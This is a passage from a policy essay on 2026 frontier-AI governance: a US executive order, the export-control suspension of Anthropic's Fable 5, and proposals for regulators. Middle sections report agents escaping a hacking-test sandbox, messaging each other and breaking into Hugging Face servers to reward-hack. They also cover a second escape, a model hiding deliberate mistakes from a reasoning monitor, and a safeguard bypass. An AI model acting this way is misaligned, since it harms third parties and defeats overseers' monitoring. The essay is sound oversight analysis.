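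Most of the order concerns defense against hackers. It required agencies to strengthen their own systems and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials would share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 3 deals with new models.

**The threshold.** Section 3(a) calls for a classified process to measure how well AI models can hack. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model," after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

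Section 3(b) required officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold for coverage. Because the threshold is secret, the company may have no other way of knowing.

**Early access.** A company may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners." Conditions must protect the company's secrets and limit how officials use the model. The 30 days end when the first outside organizations get the model, although people often describe them as ending with the public launch.

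**Choosing early users.** The company and the government may choose those trusted partners together. Anthropic had chosen Mythos Preview's first users itself.

**No mandatory license.** Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Suppose the company that made Heron, the invented hacking model, joins the framework and wants to give Heron to security firms on October 1. The NSA finds that Heron is covered. The government gets the model on September 1, tests it for 30 days and helps choose the firms. The company hopes to sell Heron to everyone in November, but officials ask it to wait until spring. The order sets no limit on that delay and provides no way to resolve the disagreement. The company may refuse because the framework is voluntary, but it must guess what officials can do to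 it under other laws.

Section 3(c) gives the company less protection than it seems to. It limits only how people may interpret section 3. Another clause preserves the authority that departments already have by law, including the power to control exports. Under a third, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A company could therefore cite the ban on mandatory licensing when arguing with officials, but it could not sue them for breaking it.

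Trump's order involved officials in the last weeks before a release, but it made nothing compulsory. Biden's 2023 order had required reports but gave officials no way to delay a launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a major developer might decline to take part in a voluntary system, that Trump's order provided no new money, and that it left unclear who would do much of the technical work.

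### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic launched its next models a week after Trump signed the order, long before agencies had to finish the framework.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. A few Project Glasswing partners get Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards |
| June 12 | At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic receives a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. It turns them off for everyone |
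| June 26 | The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

The directive applied to foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The only safe way to comply was to shut the models down worldwide. If 100 million foreigners had been using Fable 5, for example, and Anthropic had identified 99% of them by that evening, a million would still have had access, and each might have counted as a violation.

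US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which explains why the directive reached people in California. The government has not published its letter, so the exact legal basis is hard to confirm. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, described the letter as an "is informed" notice under the Export Control Reform Act. The Commerce Department uses such notices to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular export, without first writing a general rule. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

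Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government attributed the warning to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. The warning is more credible because Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. Amazon's position does not show how dangerous the weakness was.

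Anthropic complied the same day but objected publicly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence and no details of their concern. Anthropic said it had reviewed what it believed was the report behind the directive and found that other companies' models could do the same things. It also argued that no developer could make safeguards impossible to bypass, so applying a similar standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

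Anthropic had a strong argument that the government was being inconsistent. It had warned at launch that people would find narrow ways around the safeguards. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. If a narrow bypass was reason enough to withdraw Fable 5, officials could have foreseen one before June 9.

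Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, but that this directive did not follow such a process.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

On June 30 Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including older and much smaller ones, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual.

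With the government's help, Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. As with Heron's filter, a persistent user could still get through. At a 1% failure rate, 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the rare successes may not give an attacker enough detail to be useful. The new classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

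The company made several promises about later models:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release.
- Anthropic will assign technical staff to work beside those testers and provide computing power for government research.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards, and let them test the repairs.
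- It will help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already let government bodies test its models for nearly two years, so some of the promises extended existing practice. Giving officials the safeguards as well as the model was useful because the dispute had been about the safeguards. None of the promises gives officials the right to refuse a release.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first measure. Developers have an interest in a scale that makes such findings look minor, but officials had no scale on June 12. With an agreed scale, they would at least have to explain why a particular bypass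 was serious enough to justify a recall.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI complied but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default," CNN reported.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 was much less disruptive than the one on Fable 5 because no customers lost access to a model they already depended on. It was also harder to challenge, because OpenAI had received only a request, while Anthropic had received a legal order with a date and a stated authority, though little explanation. Neither officials nor OpenAI have published test results that would show how GPT-5.6 compared with other models. It is unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, but its executives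 had good reason not to after the government had shut down a competitor's best model in an evening.

The executive order should have made such arrangements more predictable. Agencies had until August 1 to finish the classified threshold and the voluntary framework. They produced a framework in August but did not publish it, although the order does not call for the framework to be classified. There is a case for keeping the threshold secret, because a public test might help attackers or let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell how long a review may take after the first 30 days, who settles a disagreement, or whether every company gets the same terms.

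The order also reduced the role of the government's main civilian experts on frontier models. It does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it gives the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only an advisory role. The NSA is probably a better judge of hacking than the center, since breaking into computer systems is part of its work. But the center had published some of its findings, and an intelligence agency has much less reason to do so.

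The center's researchers kept working and tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic reported that the researchers considered both "extraordinarily strong." If that summary is accurate, the government's specialists thought highly of the safeguards that their superiors had found inadequate.

### Is this licensing under another name?

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, called the new arrangements a "de facto" licensing system. Under an ordinary licensing system, a company cannot sell a product until an official approves it. The law normally sets out what the official must consider, and a company that is refused can appeal.

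Ball had worked in the Trump White House, and some of the sharpest criticism came from people who usually oppose regulation. The libertarian Cato Institute objected to the government imposing heavy penalties without a specific statute or published reasons. On this view, an unwritten veto is worse than a written one, because companies cannot plan for it and officials can use it to reward friends.

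Critics on the left, who had already made their case over the Pentagon's label, worried about some of the same abuses. The court papers collected in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* include a brief for Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union and another from Cato and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed their own in a personal capacity. The former national security officials, including two who had been national security advisers to Democratic presidents, warned that the appeals court's ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor." Many of these critics don't object to regulating AI, but they do object to a president deciding which company to regulate.

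The administration can answer that its order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, that the government used an existing export power, and that it returned Fable 5 to the market in under three weeks. It did not require Anthropic to seek permission before the June 9 launch. The Congressional Research Service also said the order stopped short of formal licensing. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick weakened this defense by announcing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5."

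The security case for intervening is stronger than the legal one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than almost any human expert. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. If someone had found a general way around them, any delay could have helped attackers, whereas Anthropic could switch the model back on after a false alarm. Officials therefore had good reason to act before they had complete evidence.

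That argument supports a short emergency halt better than one lasting 18 days. It also has to be weighed against the effect on Project Glasswing's partners, who were using Mythos 5 to repair software and lost it along with everyone else. The case for keeping Fable 5 offline weakened once tests showed that cheaper models could do the same, unless the government had evidence of a more serious bypass than the one Anthropic described.

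"De facto licensing" accurately describes what happened to Fable 5 between June 12 and June 30, when Anthropic could not offer it without the government's consent. It probably also fits GPT-5.6, whose first users needed official approval. It does not fit all frontier models that summer, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 without permission and the order imposed no general duty to ask for it. The phrase also wrongly suggests that the companies knew the rules, as applicants for a real license would.

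### Which evidence changed officials' minds?

Officials changed course twice in June and have not explained either decision in technical terms. The first change is easier to trace. Officials stopped sales of Fable 5 after three days because they were persuaded by a report from Amazon's researchers, though nobody has shown that the researchers recommended stopping sales.

Several things could explain the reversal. Anthropic's comparison with other models was the best evidence that the bypass was harmless, but the company had made that argument on the first day, and the controls stayed in place for more than two weeks. Officials may have wanted time to check it. The new classifier, which came later, fits the timing better, as do Anthropic's promises. When Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5, he wrote of "significant progress" in negotiations and of the company's commitment to work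 on standards for security assessments.

Officials seem to have put at least as much weight on knowing who the users were as on the strength of a model's safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet some American organizations regained access to it four days before Fable 5 returned.

Both decisions depended on technical work. Amazon's researchers found the weakness, Anthropic's repaired it and the government's tested the repair. But no published threshold obliged officials to restore the model once the tests went well, so the researchers could not know in advance what result would be good enough.

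## July to December 2026: incidents, halted training and a White House accord

Less than three weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, OpenAI discovered that its own models had broken into another company's computers while OpenAI's staff were testing how well the models could hack. The company had never planned to release the model mainly responsible. Rules about launches could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during a test. OpenAI then had to decide when to interrupt its own research, and it gave its technical staff more power over that decision than its framework gives them over a release.

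### Models escape from a hacking test

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Many copies of the models, called agents, worked on separate tasks. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access.

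The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied the sandboxes with software. They used the same service to leave messages for one another, then searched online for answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code.

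Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. On July 20, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, and it told the public a day later.

No person had told the agents to attack anyone. They were mostly cheating on the test through reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Training may have encouraged reward hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which models sometimes earned rewards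 after exploiting parts of their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken.

### Staff saw warnings and let the tests continue

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident still did not understand what the messages meant |
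| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, where agents were using the shared service to communicate | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| July 5 | Responders investigating an outage found that someone had taken administrator control of the service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Another alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face had ended |

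The June 27 advice is some evidence against the view that OpenAI would be safer if technical staff made more of the decisions. The responders had correctly traced the alert to the test, and there is no sign that an executive pressed them to keep it running. They may have thought that a model probing a network during a hacking test was doing what the test required. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

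OpenAI did let outsiders examine what had gone wrong. The security firm CrowdStrike checked the company's main findings, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published an independent report on the models' behavior. According to OpenAI (2026), the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review and received regular briefings on the new controls.

### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alert

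On August 18, OpenAI published its main procedural change, a rule for pausing a model's activity, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors watch what a model does and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

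For example, if the page goes out at 2 p.m. and the evidence is still ambiguous at 2:30, staff should pause the run even if they think the alert is probably false. On June 27, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they could have continued only with proof that the alert was a mistake.

An on-call responder can now interrupt a training run without first persuading an executive. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's gives ordinary researchers comparable power over a release.

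However, the rule is company policy, so OpenAI can change it. It lets staff pause a run but not keep it paused, and in late August the company was still working out who could approve a restart. An executive who disagrees with a pause could therefore get the run restarted an hour or a day later. OpenAI is also building software to end a test if the people it pages do not respond, and eventually wants the most severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. That would be faster, but engineers would then influence shutdowns mainly by setting the conditions in advance.

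The monitors now cover all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.) OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it. Before July, OpenAI had monitored much of its internal coding work and many of its largest training runs, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

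OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is a good reason to extend them. But OpenAI had studied the attack for weeks and, during the investigation, improved its monitoring specifically to recognize the kinds of behavior involved, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

### OpenAI slows its own training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let runs resume one by one. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It held back its largest planned run longer, until August 28. The company said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

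Tests of Astra gave OpenAI a second reason for caution. On August 7 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated every earlier model High or below. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

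Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4, but it only had to strengthen the safeguards for a launch, while OpenAI interrupted a model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had done this over hacking risks before. The government does not seem to have forced the decision, since a White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

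The researchers' evidence clearly mattered, but there is no sign that executives had to be persuaded to accept it. According to a report by the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by thezvi, Altman said that OpenAI was slowing down because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment," meaning they acted against their developers' intentions. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the changes to reporters. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, as writing that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution." Because researchers and executives agreed, the pause does not show who would have prevailed in a dispute.

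Companies made different decisions based on similar evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that a few days before OpenAI's announcement of August 18, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were strong enough to continue without slowing down. Anthropic's incidents may have been less serious or its safeguards better, but each company made that judgment about itself while preparing to go public.

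### Who approved GPT-6 Astra, and on what evidence

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model two days later. OpenAI did not have to halt development again, because it had already spent weeks building the safeguards that its framework requires at that level.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the approval in one sentence. An internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, leadership here means Altman or someone he designates. The sentence names no individual and does not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee, which could have halted the release.

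The evidence for the rating was strong but not entirely consistent. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, during which Astra found two unreported flaws.

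OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a goal and the source code of real products, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a web browser, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-protected operating system in under 12 hours.

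The outside firm Irregular got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical also requires a model to defeat "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts had shown success against only two. OpenAI could have cited either point to justify a lower rating, but it chose the stricter reading.

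The case for the safeguards depended on several layers:

- Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters checked the requests and answers as well.
- Four outside companies looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI's own searches did find new ones, which it took steps to block.
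- In a test modeled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding computer systems in 56% of cases. Astra never did.
- OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities for approved users. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under ordinary access and 92% under a program for vetted defenders.

Choosing who joins that program is therefore itself a major safety decision. An attacker who got in would get far more useful help than one who tried to trick the public version.

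OpenAI openly acknowledged the weakest part of its case, which was that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what its chain of thought revealed. In one experiment, researchers told each model to answer questions about dangerous subjects wrong on purpose and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

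Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Astra. It estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was problems that take people less than 4 minutes. The institute had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitors would work when Astra acted as an agent. OpenAI launched Astra without those results. On September 9, six days after the launch, it added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

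None of this proves that the release was reckless. Astra seemed much better behaved than the model it replaced, and researchers had asked for the hidden mistakes. But OpenAI's leadership still had to decide whether good behavior in tests could make up for a weaker ability to check that behavior. The public has seen only a summary of the technical advice it received.

### A second escape and a canceled release

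On September 20, less than three weeks after Astra's release, another OpenAI model got out of a sandbox. The internal research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It sent queries to an outside service during a training run.

An alert came after 15 minutes, within OpenAI's 30-minute target, and training stopped about two and a half hours later. If this was one of the most severe alerts, staff had half an hour from being paged to dismiss it or pause the run, and they missed that deadline by about two hours. Israel National News' *OpenAI halts training after AI model bypasses restrictions*, which cites Fortune, reports that an automatic stop also failed and staff halted the run by hand.

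The September escape was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it exposed a weakness in the 30-minute rule, because permission to stop a run is of little use if the run does not stop. OpenAI paused some of its advanced training for a second time while it made repairs. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after July had not been enough.

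OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing the model. This was a stronger step than the delay in August, and it could be the best evidence yet that test results can keep a finished model off the market. It is unclear who made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group could have recommended it, Altman or his designee could have ordered it, or the board's committee could have imposed it. If Altman canceled the release on his researchers' advice, the case resembles that of Opus 4, in which executives chose the caution that the evidence supported. If the committee overruled him, it would be the first known use of its power against the chief executive's wishes. A public explanation from a researcher or an executive cannot settle this, because the person who explains a decision may not have made it.

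### The White House accord

On September 29, while OpenAI was dealing with the second escape, the White House announced an accord on frontier AI. The accord is not legally binding, though a signatory that breaks it may lose the administration's goodwill. The same was true of the promises companies made to the Biden White House in 2023.

The promises may still matter more than they did then, because after the Fable 5 directive a company has reason to fear what officials could do if it ignores the accord. If a developer wrote the promises into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state could also fine it for breaking them.

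### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

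Part of the dispute concerned METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident with OpenAI's cooperation. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

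Both sides could be partly right, because a researcher might have permission to work with METR and still share something the company had not cleared. OpenAI has good reasons to protect some information, including security details that could help an attacker. An outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, whether METR already had permission to see it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches to judge whether dismissal was fair.

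The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI followed its rules. An evaluator like METR depends on the company's staff to explain which results look suspicious and which tests the company has not run. After October, employees might answer only the questions that managers have approved, so METR might learn less even if it still had access to the company.

California's whistleblower law probably offers little help in such a case, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. It is closer to the independent expert body that *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* said employees should be able to approach.

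These three did not resign, unlike most of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. Their case is closer to that of Margaret Mitchell at Google, which also cited the handling of confidential material. In both disputes, managers controlled what evidence could leave the company. The 30-minute rule had given OpenAI's technical staff power over a dangerous experiment, but no right to discuss it with outsiders.

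### Models that are harder to monitor

In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When it told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

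These results extend the warnings about Astra to frontier models in general. They also cast doubt on the obvious solution of ignoring what models write and watching what they do. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could see both reasoning and actions did much better than those that read only the reasoning. They also caught Astra every time it secretly worked on difficult mathematics that it could not solve without writing out its steps. But some harmful actions need little visible reasoning, and the institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring a model's reasoning.

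Even a fairly readable chain of thought can mislead. Research cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), including work by Anthropic, shows that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual motives. According to the article, Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought. Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. In simulations of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognized a test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

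Weaker monitoring affects the 30-minute rule in two opposite ways. If the model has left no reasoning to explain its actions, staff will find it harder to prove an alert false, so they should pause more often. But if the monitor misses the activity, no alert arrives and the rule never applies. The second problem is more dangerous because nobody would know about it.

Executives face a similar problem when they approve a release. Suppose the company that made Heron, the invented hacking model, thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron is hiding some of its abilities. It runs a check that never raises a false alarm, and the check finds nothing. If the check catches 95% of models that hide their abilities, the chance that Heron is hiding some falls to about 0.6%. If it catches only 11%, the chance falls to 9%. The chief executive would receive the same clean report in both cases, but she would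 learn almost nothing from it in the second.

Researchers could find it harder to stop a launch in these conditions, even if executives rely on them more to explain how far to trust a clean report. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 chose caution after tests pointed to a specific danger that executives could not rule out. A researcher who can say only that the tests have become less reliable has a weaker case against a launch, even though the model may be more dangerous.

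## June to December 2026: rival proposals for who should be able to block a model

Better tests would not settle who should be able to block a model. In his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can put to science but that science cannot answer. Some are questions of fact that would take an impossible experiment. Weinberg wrote that researchers would need about 8 billion mice to find out with 95% confidence whether a tiny dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Other trans-scientific questions are about values, and no experiment could answer them.

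Acceptable risk is trans-scientific in both ways. A company that wanted to show its model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a mass killing would need nearly 3,000 years of use without one to be 95% confident from experience alone. It has to rely instead on indirect evidence, such as tests of hacking or biology, and on somebody's judgment of how the scores relate to real attacks. Even if everyone accepted the figure of 1 in 1,000, they could still disagree about who may impose that risk on others. The company's owners and customers get much of the benefit, but an engineered disease could kill people who have never used the model.

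Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where the science ended, and that political debate should settle the rest. His argument counts against giving a veto to researchers as much as to executives, because knowing the most about a danger does not give someone the right to accept it for other people.

### Who knows enough to decide?

A public body with the right to decide still has to understand the evidence. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic took charge of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2026, and that senior officials fired him within days. The center's other staff reportedly had orders to stop work for much of the period after Mythos Preview appeared, and could not talk to other agencies. They did test Fable 5's safeguards that summer, so the government had some expertise but did not use it consistently.

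In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of this objection. He writes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects early enough to manage them easily. For those reasons, Anthropic at first supported only laws that made companies disclose more. Amodei now thinks the flaws that Mythos Preview found have made the danger definite enough to justify binding rules.

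Officials could borrow expertise from the companies, but the regulator might then come to serve the industry it was supposed to control, a problem known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture by frightening people. In August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compared Amodei's proposed regulator to the offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and said China would not accept the same constraints.

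Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy proposal published alongside Amodei's essay, would cover only models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds make the charge that Anthropic wants to burden small rivals weak. Large companies could still shape the standards in their own favor, since they employ most of the people who know how to write the tests.

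The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models so that the government can get expertise without depending on developers. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The research centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI companies' money. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. This would improve the evidence but take more time, and the public would still learn little about how officials used it.

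### Three designs for a gatekeeper

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that American stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. AI companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would begin with tests developed in consultation with the companies and later write secret ones, so developers could not train their models to pass.

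Amodei prefers a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block or reverse a release. The comparison helps explain the power he wants, but AI regulators would lack the decades of accident records that aviation officials have. And unlike airline passengers, the people at risk would not have chosen to be exposed.

Ball's design relies least on the state. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written before he joined OpenAI, he proposed that governments license private certifiers and let developers decide whether to join. Those that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

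| | Hassabis | Amodei and Anthropic | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The standards body, under federal oversight | Congress and a federal agency | Private certifiers that hold a government license |
| Who tests? | The standards body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | The developer, then an agency or outsiders it has approved | The certifier |
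| Who can block a release? | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market | The agency | Nobody, but the certifier can withdraw certification and the legal protection that comes with it |
| Who pays? | Mostly the industry | Developers engage their evaluators; government and industry make sure evaluators have funding | Presumably developers, as the certifiers' customers |
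| Who hears appeals? | Hassabis names nobody | The courts, in some form | A developer could try another certifier or launch without one |

Suppose Heron, the invented hacking model, fails its test. Under the final version of Hassabis's plan, its developer could not sell it in the United States. Hassabis proposes no equivalent of the appeals open to a broker punished by FINRA, who can go to the SEC and then to a federal court. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency's powers would come with "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards, so the developer could probably ask a judge to review the decision. Under Ball's framework, the developer could launch Heron anyway and risk being liable for what customers did with it.

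Ball's plan is less convincing for catastrophes than for harms a company can pay for, because a developer cannot pay damages larger than everything it owns. Competing for customers would also give certifiers a reason to be lenient, although Ball would let the government revoke a negligent certifier's license. Amodei would instead keep existing liability, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so a company that followed every rule could still owe damages if it had been careless. Ball needs to offer companies legal protection as a reward for joining because his system is optional, while Amodei's would be compulsory.

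Hassabis quickly won support from the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, TechCentral reported. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, was skeptical of the voluntary stage, arguing that comparable international bodies had worked only because countries or banks that ignored them faced real consequences. He warned that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while giving governments "cover to appear to be doing something."

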